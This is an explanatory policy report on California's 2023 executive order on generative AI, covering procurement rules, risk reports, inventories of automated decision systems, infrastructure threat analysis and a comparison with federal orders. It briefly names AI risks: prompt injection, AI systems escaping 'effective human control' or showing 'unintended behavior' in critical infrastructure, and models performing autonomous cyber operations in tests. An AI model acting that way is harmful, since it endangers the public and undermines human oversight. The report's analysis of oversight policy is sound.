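# California Executive Order N-12-23 on Generative AI (September 2023)

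## What the order required and whom it bound

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Executive Order N-12-23 on September 6, 2023. It required the state agencies under his authority to study generative AI, write rules for buying and using it, train their staff, and analyze the threat it poses to the state's energy infrastructure. It placed no duties on AI companies. The last deadlines fell in January 2025.

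Generative AI, or GenAI in the state's documents, means AI models that produce new text, images, audio, video or code. The State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023) has no definitions section. The closest it comes to a definition is a recital (an opening "whereas" clause that gives a reason for the order) about technology "generating novel text, images, and other content."

ChatGPT had been public for about nine months when Newsom signed the order. *SB 313 (Dodd)* (2023), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis of a bill on the state's own use of AI, treats ChatGPT, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Bing Chat as familiar to most readers. It attributes their advance over earlier tools to scale and ease of use, since people could now make requests in plain language.

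Many of the companies building these tools were in California, and Newsom emphasized this in the order's recitals. He credited the state with 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies, and San Francisco and San Jose with a quarter of all AI patents, conference papers and companies "globally." The first figure matches a count in Axios' *AI boom's big winners are all in four states* (2023) of the Forbes AI 50, which is a magazine's selection of promising companies, not a ranking of the whole industry. The second probably comes from *Building AI cities* (Muro, Jacobs and Liu, 2023), which found that the two metro areas held about a quarter of AI papers, patents and companies in 2021. Its data covered 384 metro areas in the United States, so "globally" looks like a mistake.

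California had laws on particular applications of AI, such as autonomous vehicles, bots and drones, but it did "not regulate AI as such," the Judiciary Committee's staff wrote. No bill regulating the development or deployment of AI passed in the 2023 session, which Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *California's Legislative Session Ends Without Action on AI* (2023) called a surprise to many, given the state's record on consumer protection. *California at the Forefront* (2024), a background paper from the California Senate Governmental Organization Committee, reports that SB 313, which would have created an Office of Artificial Intelligence, stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee. AB 331, a ban on discrimination through automated decision tools, stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The Legislature did pass AB 302, which requires an inventory of the state's high-risk automated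 decision systems, and SCR 17, a resolution endorsing the White House's principles for safe AI. It also adopted a resolution drafted by an AI three weeks before the order, according to HSF Kramer's *California Governor Sets Path Toward State Use and Regulation of AI* (2023).

### What a California executive order can do

An executive order in California is an instruction from the governor to the officials below him. The Attorney General's office set out this doctrine in 1980 and repeated it in *Opinion No. 92-804* (1992). The state constitution gives the governor the "supreme executive power" and the duty to see that officials faithfully execute the law, and the Government Code gives him supervision over the conduct of executive officers. He may therefore direct those officers in writing, even where no statute expressly provides for the order. But he may not use an order to amend a statute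 or qualify how it operates.

Newsom could use an executive order to change how agencies buy software because they already do that work under his supervision. He could not use one to make a company test a model before release, which would have required a statute. He also could not bind the courts or the Legislature.

A governor's authority is less certain over the attorney general, the controller, the treasurer and several other executive officers, whom Californians elect separately, according to the California State Assembly's *The Executive Branch*. SCOCAblog's legal commentary *A Governor Probably Can Stop Capital Cases by Executive Order* holds that the governor prevails in a conflict, though the courts have the final word. Newsom did not need to test the point, because he assigned the general agency duties to agencies "subject to my authority." The order gives cities and counties no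 duties, and one sentence rules out reading it as permission for them to buy generative AI with state funds.

Under its closing paragraph, the order creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court against the state, its agencies or its employees. A resident who lost benefits because of a faulty AI tool might have a claim under another law, but not under this order. Advocacy groups could not use it to sue over a late report either, so enforcing the deadlines was left to the governor.

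The order affects companies only indirectly. *California Executive Order N-12-23 (State use of GenAI)* (2023), an entry in the AI policy catalog AGORA, classifies the order as applying primarily to government. *Governor Newsom Issues Executive Order on Use, Procurement, and Development* (2023), a note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, agrees but warns that the resulting guidelines and studies could become the basis for private-sector rules.

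*California charts the future of AI* (2023), a Brookings commentary published six days after the signing, put more weight on the state's purchasing power. California had a budget of $310.8 billion, and technology firms do not want to build a different version of a product for each state. Without national standards, the commentary argued, firms that sell to California would meet its specifications everywhere. This is plausible, but only a small part of a state budget goes to software, and the state's leverage depends on how demanding the specifications are, which Newsom left to the agencies.

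### The seven directives

Three bodies have the central roles. The Government Operations Agency (GovOps), a cabinet-level agency, leads the generative AI work across the administration, according to its *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order*. The California Department of Technology (CDT) is part of GovOps. Its director is the state's chief information officer and sets technology policy for other departments. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) houses the cybersecurity and threat assessment centers that Newsom made responsible for the infrastructure analysis.

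The table follows the numbering of the order. Directives 3 and 5 have several parts.

| No. | Who must act | What they must do | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GovOps, CDT, Office of Data and Innovation, Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development | Draft a report to the governor on the most beneficial uses of generative AI in state government and on its risks | 60 days (November 5, 2023) |
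| 2 | The two Cal OES centers, with CDT, the Military Department and the Highway Patrol | Analyze threats to critical energy infrastructure; develop a strategy for assessing other critical infrastructure; brief the governor in secret | March 2024 |
| 3a | GovOps, CDT, Department of General Services, Cal OES cybersecurity center | Issue guidelines on purchasing, use and required training | January 2024 |
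| 3b | GovOps, CDT, Office of Data and Innovation | Develop guidelines for judging a tool's effect on vulnerable communities | July 2024 |
| 3c | GovOps, CDT, Department of General Services | Update project approval, procurement and contract terms | January 2025 |
| 3d | All agencies under the governor | Submit an inventory of high-risk uses to CDT, and maintain it | 60 days, then ongoing |
| 3e | All agencies under the governor | Consider where generative AI could improve their operations | No date |
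| 3f | CDT | Set up test environments ("sandboxes") for pilot projects | March 2024 |
| 3g | All agencies under the governor | Consider pilot projects | July 2024 |
| 4 | GovOps, CDT and four other bodies | Involve the Legislature, vulnerable communities and state employees' organizations in this work | No date |
| 5a | GovOps, CDT, Department of Human Resources, Labor and Workforce Development Agency | Offer staff training on approved tools | July 2024 |
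| 5b | GovOps, Department of Human Resources, Labor and Workforce Development Agency | Set criteria for judging the effect on state workers, with guidelines for supporting them | January 1, 2025 |
| 6 | Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development, with GovOps | Pursue a partnership with UC Berkeley and Stanford; hold a joint summit | Summit in 2024 |
| 7 | Agencies' legal counsel | Consider how generative AI affects the rules each agency administers; recommend updates | Periodically |

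Most of the deadlines specify a month but not a day. "By January 2024" could mean the first of the month or the end of it, so nobody can exactly measure a delay of a few weeks.

The three purchasing steps build on one another. General guidelines came first, equity guidelines followed six months later, and the new contract terms were to draw on the analysis and feedback from both. The order does not halt purchases in the meantime, forbid agencies to use generative AI tools before the guidelines exist, or ban any particular use outright. One focus of the report and the guidelines is consequential decisions, meaning those that affect a person's access to essential goods and services such as benefits, housing or health care. The order does not require a human to review these decisions.

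The strength of each directive depends on its verb. The firm duties are to "issue" guidelines, "perform" the infrastructure analysis, "update" the contract terms, "establish" the test environments, and "conduct and submit" the inventory, and anyone can check whether these were done. The duties on adoption are much weaker. Agencies "shall consider" purchases and pilots, so an agency that considered a pilot and decided against it has complied. Any pilot an agency does run must take place in a controlled setting and measure both how the tool improves Californians' access to services and how it supports employees in their work. Agency lawyers, too, need only "consider and periodically evaluate." The business office must "pursue" a partnership with the two universities, which is about as much as a governor can require, since one of them is private.

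A single directive can also combine mandatory and weaker wording. The purchasing guidelines "shall address" safety, algorithmic discrimination, data privacy and notice when generative AI has produced material, but they only "should build on" the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the federal NIST AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is a voluntary guide to identifying and managing AI risks that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023. The agencies revise the guidelines as often as they "deem appropriate."

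The inventory covers only high-risk uses of generative AI, though much of the known harm from automated decisions came from older software. The Judiciary Committee's analysis cites ProPublica's 2016 investigation of risk scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, which found that Black defendants were 77 percent more likely to be scored as a higher risk for future violent crime. Such software ranks people but doesn't generate content, so a California agency using it would not have had to report it under directive 3d, whereas AB 302 does cover such systems.

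### Bioterrorism, cyberattacks and human control

The order discusses catastrophic risks, which is unusual for an order about government purchasing. In the recitals, Newsom called for "measured guardrails" against risks that include bioterrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation, deception and discrimination. A footnote at this point in the signed copy of the State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23*, missing from the state's web version, cites the malicious-use section of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Risk*. On that page, the organization argues that AI could help non-experts make biological weapons and that people could lose control of advanced systems. It also advises against letting AI systems oversee critical infrastructure unless they have been proved safe. The recitals impose no requirements, and citing the page does not mean endorsing all of it, but the footnote shows that whoever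 drafted the order was reading the literature on extreme risks as well as on bias.

Directive 2 turned some of that concern into a duty to analyze threats to critical infrastructure, starting with energy. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water and communications whose failure would endanger the public. The analysis had to include threats that "could lead to mass casualty events and environmental emergencies." The agencies' recommendations had to cover regular testing and monitoring to catch "unintended behavior," and ways to keep systems "under effective human control." That last phrase is broad enough to cover both hackers using AI as a tool and operators losing control of a system because they gave it a job it does badly.

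The order does not define "effective human control." The human-control requirement applies to public recommendations, which the agencies had to make only "where appropriate," after a classified briefing to the governor. The recommendations were advisory and did not require utilities to change how they run their equipment or developers to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

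### Reception in September 2023

Newsom presented the order as a middle course. "We're neither frozen by the fears nor hypnotized by the upside," he said in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California*, where he also compared the technology to the arrival of the internet and promised to consult experts. In an interview carried by The Japan Times, he spoke of "a Pandora's box being opened" and said the state wanted it "done in a safe way." He was already cautious about regulation before the order. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom wants to shape AI's future. Can California lead the way?* reported that he said at a conference in May that "the biggest mistake" politicians can make is to assert themselves "without first seeking to understand." The order consists largely of studies and guidelines, which fits that view.

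Business groups welcomed the order. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote in *Governor Orders California Agencies to Study AI Uses, Risks* that the order "should help to nurture" the opportunities AI presents. Peter Leroe-Muñoz of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group told the Los Angeles Times that he was pleased with how the governor's office had engaged with technology companies. Their support is unsurprising because the order imposed requirements on their members only as sellers to the state.

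The child-safety group Common Sense Media saw the order as a first step. Its chief executive, Jim Steyer, told the same newspaper that the state needed major protections "and you have to do that legislatively." He was right, at least about any rule that would bind companies.

A different complaint was that the order contained little new. Symon (2023), in *Gov. Newsom Signs Executive Order Over AI Development Throughout California*, quoted Meghan Lewis, a technology consultant in Los Angeles, who said that much of it was "either already being done or was likely to happen anyway." Her claim has considerable support. The two federal guides already existed, AB 302's inventory was moving through the Legislature, and SB 313 would have made agencies tell people when generative AI was communicating with them, a requirement similar to the notice that the purchasing guidelines had to address. Her claim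 fits the infrastructure analysis and the new contract terms less well, because none of the 2023 bills on the California Senate Governmental Organization Committee's list called for either.

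## The state's reports and its rules for buying generative AI

The order's first product was the State of California's *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023), published that November. It surveys how agencies might use generative AI and what might go wrong.

The agencies sorted the possible benefits into six groups: summarizing and classifying material such as public comments; tailoring services to different groups of people; translating documents or converting them to formats such as braille; writing and explaining software code; finding patterns in large datasets; and saving fuel, energy and other resources. Some of the examples do not need generative AI. The report lists fraud detection as an established use of conventional AI, but also as a use for generative AI in health care claims and tax filings. Older software can also plan routes for buses and waste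 trucks, which is one of the report's examples of saving resources.

The agencies sorted the risks into the seven categories of the NIST framework and an eighth they added for the workforce. Within each category they distinguished three kinds of risk: shared risks, which older AI poses to about the same degree; amplified risks, which generative AI makes worse; and new risks, which arise from generative AI's ability to produce convincing content. The table gives examples.

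| Category | Shared or amplified risk | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Validity and reliability | Outdated training data (amplified) | Invented information that the model presents as true |
| Safety | Misuse in systems affecting housing, health care or criminal justice (amplified) | Help with making or acquiring weapons of mass destruction |
| Accountability and transparency | Vendors that do not disclose the AI in their products (amplified) | Unclear liability for harmful output |
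| Security and resiliency | Corrupted training data (amplified) | Prompt injection, meaning text that manipulates a model into undesirable actions |
| Explainability and interpretability | Decisions that nobody can explain (shared) | Users who mistake a model's account of its answer for logical thinking |
| Privacy | Personal data that is hard to erase from a model (amplified) | Private details that a model recreates or infers |
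| Fairness | Uneven accuracy across groups of people (shared) | Weaker performance in languages other than English |
| Workforce | Job displacement (amplified) | None listed |

In a one-sentence entry on weapons, the agencies wrote that generative AI "may enable bad actors to design, synthesize, or acquire" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They later mentioned the engineering of dangerous biological materials. They did not estimate how likely any of this was or propose a specific measure against it. Purchasing rules could do little to prevent it, because someone who wants to build a weapon does not need a tool that a state agency bought.

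The report also proposes three levels of oversight. Low-risk tools need ordinary monitoring. For moderate-risk tools, agencies should run short evaluations that compare the work with and without the tool. High-risk tools need testing before release, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), then continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal decisions.

The agencies went further than the order on human review, calling it "critical" to have a human reviewer wherever generative AI contributes to a decision about program eligibility or safety-net benefits. The State of California's *Artificial Intelligence Introduction*, the AI chapter of the state's administrative manual as of February 2025, later made human review policy. It requires executive agencies to have a person verify any generative AI output they use to make decisions.

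### The purchasing rules

GovOps, CDT and three other departments released *GenAI Guidelines for Public Sector Procurement, Uses and Training* on March 21, 2024. The guidelines cover both intentional purchases, in which an agency sets out to buy a generative AI product, and incidental purchases, in which it buys something else that includes a generative AI component. They apply to purchases at any price, including consultants and other services as well as software.

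The state's rules for buying generative AI took effect in stages, according to the State of California's *Generative AI Toolkit for Procurement, Use, and Training*. From April 30, 2024, vendors had to disclose generative AI, and agencies had to consult the California Department of Technology (CDT) about every purchase that involved it. From July 1, agencies had to consult CDT only about moderate-risk and high-risk tools.

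The state rewrote much of this within a year. The California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 25-01* (2025) announced new policies effective February 20, 2025, and the Department of General Services gave departments until March 20 to fully implement the purchasing changes. The table compares the March 2024 steps with the current ones, as set out in the administrative manual and the Department of General Services' *GenAI Procurement Policy & Procedures* (2025).

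| Step | March 2024 guidelines | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor disclosure | Every solicitation asks bidders to disclose any generative AI on a fact sheet | Every written solicitation still asks, but bidders report only AI that they deliver or that has a material impact; no fact sheet |
| Risk evaluation | The agency's chief information officer (CIO) evaluates every purchase | The agency completes a risk form before award, with exemptions for some low-risk purchases |
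| CDT consultation | Required for all purchases; from July 2024, only for moderate and high risk | CDT receives the form at every risk level; consultation is mandatory for moderate and high risk |
| Contract terms | Special terms that the CIO and CDT identify | Standard AI terms in all contracts; special terms for moderate and high risk |
| Reporting | The agency reports contracts that involve generative AI | The agency labels each purchase "GenAI" in the state's financial system |
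| Later changes | CDT reviews amendments that add generative AI, modify it or change its risk level | The contractor discloses changes, and the contract manager takes them to the CIO |

The disclosure rule changed the most. In 2024, a bidder had to report any generative AI in its product or service, including a subcontractor's, or be disqualified. Bidders now have to report it if it is part of what they deliver, or if it "materially impacts" a state system, the risk to the state or the performance of the contract. Failure to report "may" lead to disqualification. The state's lawyers, in the California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025), summarized the change as shifting the duty of notification to the bidder. The new test should spare agencies a lot of trivial disclosures, but it leaves the first judgment about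 what is material to the vendor.

The main form for judging risk is SIMM 5305-F. In the first part, the CIO records what data the AI system will handle, what the agency will use the system for and how much harm a security breach could do. The highest rating in this part becomes the system's overall rating. Only moderate-risk and high-risk systems need the second part, which has 20 mandatory safeguards and questions about transparency, human oversight and equity.

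CDT first released the form in January 2024. The revision history in the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) lists a minor update in July 2024 and a major one in February 2025. The major update restructured the questions and added sections on data types and safeguards. Since August 2025, the CIO has also had to confirm that the department's labor relations officer has reviewed the form. In October 2025, the California Department of Technology's *New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms* (2025) introduced a shorter, partly pre-filled version for low-risk office uses. The California Department of General Services' *February 2026 Revision Summary* (2026) lists only minor wording changes to the acceptable-use policy, including a reference to the form. In March 2026, another state order, N-5-26, asked for recommendations on new vendor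 certifications, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

### A benefits chatbot and a translation contract

Suppose a state agency wants to buy a chatbot to answer questions from people applying for food benefits, which counts as an intentional purchase. Before inviting bids, the agency identifies the need, researches the market and completes the risk form, which lists chatbots as moderate risk. If this one will also handle Social Security numbers or case details, the rating rises to high. With either rating, the agency must also complete the second part of the form, consult CDT and include special terms in the contract. If it tests a proof of concept first, it must use a CDT-approved sandbox and only public data. At launch, it must tell users that they are dealing with generative AI and give them a way to reach a person, a duty that SB 896 has since written into law. If the vendor later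 changes the AI, the contract manager must take the change to the CIO, and the agency must complete a new form to switch on features that the original did not cover.

One of the 20 safeguards requires the system's workflow to include human verification of the accuracy of its output. This fits the purchase awkwardly because a live chatbot replies before any employee can check the answer. The form's sample measures include a curated set of validated answers to common questions, which would help but would remove much of the flexibility that makes generative AI attractive for the job.

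Suppose the same agency hires a firm to translate its benefit notices, without asking for AI, and the firm drafts the translations with a language model. Under the 2024 rules for such incidental purchases, the firm had to disclose the model on the fact sheet, and the agency had to consult its CIO before awarding the contract. Today the firm first decides whether its use of the model has a material impact. The manual's examples of material impact include using generative AI to examine nonpublic data and to draft deliverables without human review. The firm could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report if it puts generic notices through the model and has a professional translator check every line, but not if it puts in letters containing clients' names and case details.

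If the firm discloses its use of AI, the agency fills in the risk form. Translation tools count as low risk when they handle no confidential data, so the agency would send the form to CDT and go ahead. If the tool handles clients' personal data, it counts as high risk and follows the same path as the chatbot. The case is harder if the firm starts using a model in the second year of the contract. The firm must report a material change, and the contract manager must watch for unreported AI, but a finished translation may not show how the firm produced it.

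The public cannot easily check how an agency rated either purchase, because completed risk forms are confidential and may be exempt from disclosure under state law.

### Deadlines, pilots and results

The state published all the main reports and rules, most of them late. Where a deadline specified a month but no day, the delay shown in the table runs from the last day of that month.

| Product | Deadline | Delivered | Delay |
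|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks report | November 5, 2023 | November 2023 | Less than four weeks |
| Purchasing guidelines | January 2024 | March 21, 2024 | About seven weeks |
| Equity guidelines | July 2024 | December 2024 | Four to five months |
| Contract terms | January 2025 | February 20, 2025 | About three weeks |
| Workforce reports | July 2024 (training); January 1, 2025 (effect on workers) | July 2024; July 2025 | None; about six months |

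The delay in the equity guidelines had the most practical effect. Agencies had to consider pilot projects by July 2024 without the state's method for judging how a tool might affect vulnerable communities. The delay also left little time to build the guidelines into the contract terms. The guidelines came out in December, when the state was already showing draft terms to vendors. GovTech reported a forum on December 16, with comments due three days later.

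The pilots were small at first. A state notice on the bidding site BidNet Direct described plans for five calls for ideas, each on a problem a state agency had identified. Vendors would receive a nominal payment and about six months in a CDT sandbox to test a solution. By June 2026, pilot projects were helping businesses file taxes and supporting state employees who work on homelessness, according to *California admits using high-risk AI*, a CalMatters news article published by KPBS.

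Poppy, an assistant for state employees, is the clearest case of a pilot growing into a general system. It runs on language models such as Anthropic's Claude, and employees can use it to draft documents, research policy or build their own AI tools. KPBS reported that 67 departments had contributed to the pilot and that the state planned to begin a statewide rollout in July 2026. That level of participation suggests wide interest, but it doesn't show whether Poppy saved time or improved anyone's work. The article has no such results for Poppy or the other pilots. Since the order required the effects of pilots to be measured, agencies should have had figures to publish.

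The Department of Cannabis Control came closest to reporting a measured result in the state's inventories. It tested an image analyzer on hundreds of pictures of cannabis packaging and found the analyzer's judgments "very comparable" to those of human inspectors. The department gave no accuracy rate, and the tool was still in development.

### Whether the state knows what it uses

The order required agencies to send CDT an inventory of their high-risk uses of generative AI within 60 days. In March 2024, about four months after that deadline, the purchasing guidelines extended the requirement to all uses but postponed it, with the note "Direction will be provided at a later date." The State of California toolkit repeated that sentence later that year. In February 2025, the administrative manual limited the requirement to high-risk uses again, with inventories due only "upon request." According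 to *Technology Letter 25-01*, the inventory is for annual reporting to the Legislature. None of these documents requires publication, and none indicates that CDT published an inventory under the order or that every agency submitted one.

The state did publish inventories under AB 302, a 2023 law on high-risk automated decision systems. The law defines these as systems that assist or replace human judgment in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, whether or not they use generative AI. It also applies to bodies outside the governor's agencies, such as California State University (CSU). It doesn't cover a drafting assistant that nobody uses for such decisions, which may be why Poppy and CSU's ChatGPT contract are missing from the inventories.

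The California Department of Technology contacted 204 agencies for the first inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). Of the 198 that replied, none reported a high-risk system. This was hard to believe because the corrections department had been using COMPAS, a commercial tool for assessing offenders, for at least a decade. The Employment Development Department had also used fraud detection software that paused benefits for 600,000 Californians in the last week of 2020, as KPBS noted, citing the Legislative Analyst's Office.

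The California Department of Technology (CDT) published its second *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* in June 2026, about five months after the annual deadline. It covers 182 agencies, fewer than the first, largely because California State University answered as one body instead of 24. Of these, 175 replied and CDT excused the other seven, some of which were already covered by another agency's response. Four agencies reported the eight systems below.

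| System | Agency | Function | Status | Generative AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Assesses prisoners' needs and recommends programs | In use | No |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Scores the likelihood of a new felony arrest within three years | In use | No |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Recommends sanctions and discharge from parole | In use | No |
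| Proctorio | CSU | Flags possible cheating in online exams | In use | No |
| Turnitin AI writing detection | CSU | Estimates whether a student used AI to write an assignment | In use | No; it detects generative AI |
| Thomson Reuters Unemployment Insurance Fraud Detect | Employment Development | Ranks claims by fraud risk | In use | No |
| Cannabis Product Image Analyzer | Cannabis Control | Checks whether packaging might attract children | In development | Yes, from OpenAI |
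| Customized GPT | CSU | Screened job applicants for minimum qualifications | Dropped in October 2025 | Yes |

CDT's descriptions of the six systems in use give no sign that any is generative, so the order's inventory would have missed them all. The systems score, rank or flag people, often using a fixed set of factors, and the consequences can be serious. For instance, a prisoner with the highest score on the static risk assessment cannot enter the state's community reentry programs, and the corrections department cannot change an automated score even on appeal. The cannabis analyzer falls under both sets of rules, and the department responsible for it completed a generative AI risk assessment, which CDT reviewed.

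The California Department of Technology (CDT) told the Legislature that it had interviewed the agencies that reported high-risk systems. It asked whether they had turned on the relevant features, whether the system materially affected people, and whether staff used its output for immediate decisions or as part of a broader review. Six more agencies then withdrew seven systems, including one that the Department of Finance uses to analyze bills, and CDT agreed with each withdrawal. CDT also let agencies report additional systems after the first deadline. Each agency made the final decision, under what CDT calls a "federated governance model."

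Victoria Copeland of UCLA and Stevie Glaberson of Georgetown Law argued in the CalMatters article *California’s AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* that the law depends entirely on agencies reporting on themselves, with no verification and no penalty for leaving a system out. When they requested the data behind the first inventory, the state sent them one spreadsheet with the word "no" beside every agency.

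Their point about verification is slightly too strong for the second inventory, since CDT did question agencies that answered yes. But those interviews could only confirm or remove systems agencies had already reported. CDT describes no comparable check on agencies that answered no, the source of the first inventory's errors. Copeland and Glaberson named two systems they believe are still missing: one that has led to cuts to home care for disabled Californians, and one that predicts the risk level of people on Medi-Cal, the state's health coverage for low-income residents.

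## Infrastructure threats and the comparison with federal action

Less public information exists about the infrastructure analysis, due by March 2024, than about anything else the order required. Newsom did not explain why the analysis had to start with energy, but water, communications and hospitals all depend on electricity.

In December 2023, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described three ways AI can threaten a power grid, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Attackers can use AI as a tool, for example to trick a utility's employees into revealing sensitive information. They can also manipulate an AI system that the utility relies on. Third, a badly designed AI system can do damage without any attacker, which matters more as operators hand work over to AI. By July 2025, California's main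 grid operator was about to become the first in North America to manage outages with AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025).

### What Cal OES has disclosed

Much of the public information about the threat analysis comes from Newsom. In September 2024 he signed SB 896, which wrote parts of the order into law. In his signing message, Newsom (2024) wrote that Cal OES had been working with frontier model companies to analyze risks to energy infrastructure and had convened power providers to share information about threats and security strategies. He did not name the companies or describe any findings. He directed the office to assess water infrastructure next and communications shortly after.

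Newsom did not say whether Cal OES had finished the energy analysis, although the deadline had passed six months earlier. Freddie Rodriguez, then an Assembly member, also described it as a work in progress in CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization*. The order also called for updates, so Cal OES could have finished a first version on time and kept working.

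Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* (2025) reports that in the year to June 2024, the state's cybersecurity task force revived its critical infrastructure subcommittee to focus on generative AI risks and on outreach to particular sectors. The Cybersecurity Integration Center, one of the two centers Newsom made responsible for the analysis, also consulted private-sector experts on how generative AI might help attackers or defenders.

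The center had limited capacity for this work. It issued 111 cyber advisories that year and estimated that its existing duties on generative AI threats alone would require it to triple its output. Its laboratory for industrial control systems covered only energy and used older equipment that a single utility had donated. The center planned to add water and communications, the two sectors Newsom had named.

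Neither public recommendations from the energy analysis nor any of the annual summaries that SB 896 requires can be found. *Reports*, the State of California's list of its generative AI studies, had five entries in July 2026, none of them on infrastructure. In August 2026, Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* had none of the required summaries and no entries for 2026. Cal OES may have sent summaries to lawmakers without posting them. It may also have decided that public recommendations were not appropriate, which the order allowed.

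SB 896 made publication of the analysis less likely. The statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Government Code section 11549.65*, requires Cal OES to perform the analysis "as appropriate" and give it to the governor, with recommendations if appropriate. The Legislature receives only a "high-level summary" each year. The statute omits the order's call for public recommendations and does not require Cal OES to publish the summary.

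Secrecy makes sense here because a list of weak points in the grid would help anyone planning to attack it. Publishing general advice on testing and human control would carry much less risk, and the order asked for recommendations on both. Sixteen months after the deadline, Senator Jerry McNerney said that California had "no standardized approach to human oversight of AI systems in critical infrastructure," which suggests that any recommendations Cal OES made in private had not produced one.

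McNerney's bill, SB 833, is an example of a more specific rule. The version before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025 would require state agencies that use AI to run critical infrastructure to have a person monitor it in real time and approve each action in advance. If prior approval would be too disruptive, agencies could review the system's actions periodically instead. This exception is large because AI is often most useful to a grid operator when there is little time for approval.

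### The AI Cyber Defense Program

On August 10, 2026, Newsom announced an AI Cyber Defense Program within the same cybersecurity center. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026) lists three instructions:

- The center must set up the program and use AI to find vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to incidents.
- Agencies must give local governments and infrastructure operators more access to advanced security tools, including AI-enabled ones.
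- Every state agency must have an AI cybersecurity officer.

The announcement includes no budget or deadline for the program and no findings from the energy analysis. The program focuses on cyberattacks, so it does little about AI systems that fail without an attacker.

Newsom said he acted mainly because AI developers had recently disclosed that their systems could carry out sophisticated cyber operations on their own in controlled tests, and because federal support for state and local cybersecurity was shrinking. The Trump administration had proposed cutting CISA's budget by about $707 million, or roughly 30 percent. Federal funding had also ended in late 2025 for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which had monitored threats for thousands of state and local governments for free. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the state now sponsors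 free membership in the center for its public bodies, which fills part of that gap.

### Biden's order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, less than eight weeks after Newsom signed his. Biden's order was much broader. It covered the subjects in the table as well as immigration, competition and civil rights, and it placed duties on some AI companies.

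| Subject | California's order | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Energy analysis by March 2024, then a strategy for other sectors | Assessments of all 16 federal sectors by January 29, 2024, repeated yearly |
| Government use | Guidelines, training, pilots and an inventory of high-risk generative AI | Binding rules from the White House budget office on most AI, with public inventories |
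| Purchasing | Guidelines, then new contract terms | Budget office rules on buying AI |
| Developers | No duties | Reports to the government on the largest models |

The federal infrastructure assessments were faster and broader than California's, and GAO has publicly documented their faults. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for election infrastructure. GAO checked them against six steps and found none completed all six. All 17 identified uses of AI, and 16 identified ways to reduce the risks. But only one addressed how likely a harmful event was, and none measured the level of risk, which depends on both likelihood and harm. Without that measure, agencies could not tell which dangers to deal with first.

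The agencies partly blamed the 90-day deadline, and the Department of Homeland Security's template had omitted some of the steps missing from their assessments. California gave its centers more than twice as long to assess a single sector, which may have produced better work, but outsiders cannot check whether it did. GAO withheld which sectors particular findings concerned because the information was sensitive, but it still reported what the assessments lacked. California could probably allow a similar review of its own analysis without revealing the grid's vulnerabilities.

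Biden's budget office issued the main federal rules on government use of AI in March 2024, in memorandum M-24-10. Federal agencies had to appoint chief AI officers and publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. If a system could affect people's rights or safety, agencies had to adopt minimum safeguards by December 1, 2024, or stop using it, unless they obtained an extension or waiver. These rules were stricter than California's order in that they covered older predictive software as well as generative AI and set a definite consequence for missing the deadline.

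California issued its AI purchasing guidelines in March 2024, six months before the federal Office of Management and Budget issued M-24-18, its memorandum on buying AI. The memorandum required federal agencies to share information about their AI purchases, manage risks to rights and safety, and encourage competition among vendors. California's guidelines focused on disclosure and risk, with much less emphasis on competition.

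The two orders differed most in what they required of developers. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents emergency powers over industry, to demand information from companies training very large models. The initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, it was 10^23. Companies above the threshold had to report their training plans, protections against theft and safety test results. Newsom's order had no such requirement, and it did not oblige the frontier companies that worked with Cal OES to cooperate.

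### What California borrowed

California issued its order before Biden issued his. It drew on two older, nonbinding federal documents: the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022, and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework.

The Blueprint's influence is easy to trace. It has five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. The four subjects that California required its purchasing guidelines to address follow the first four in the same sequence. A footnote in the order also cites the Blueprint's page on discrimination.

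Newsom's order left out parts of the Blueprint. The order's notice requirement covered whether generative AI had produced the material, but not how an automated system had reached a decision. It also omitted the fifth principle, a right to deal with a person instead of a machine. The agencies restored part of that principle by telling departments to give chatbot users a way to reach a human.

The agencies took their method of sorting and managing risks from NIST's AI risk management framework. Their first report used the framework's categories, and the California Department of Technology designed its risk form to align with both the framework and the order. The Biden administration relied on the same framework, so a vendor selling to both the state and federal governments could reuse some of its paperwork.

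### After the revocation

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended the reporting duty for developers and the requirement for yearly AI assessments of infrastructure, less than two weeks before the second round of assessments was due. The agencies kept their general duty to assess risks to their sectors, because that duty comes from a 2021 defense law.

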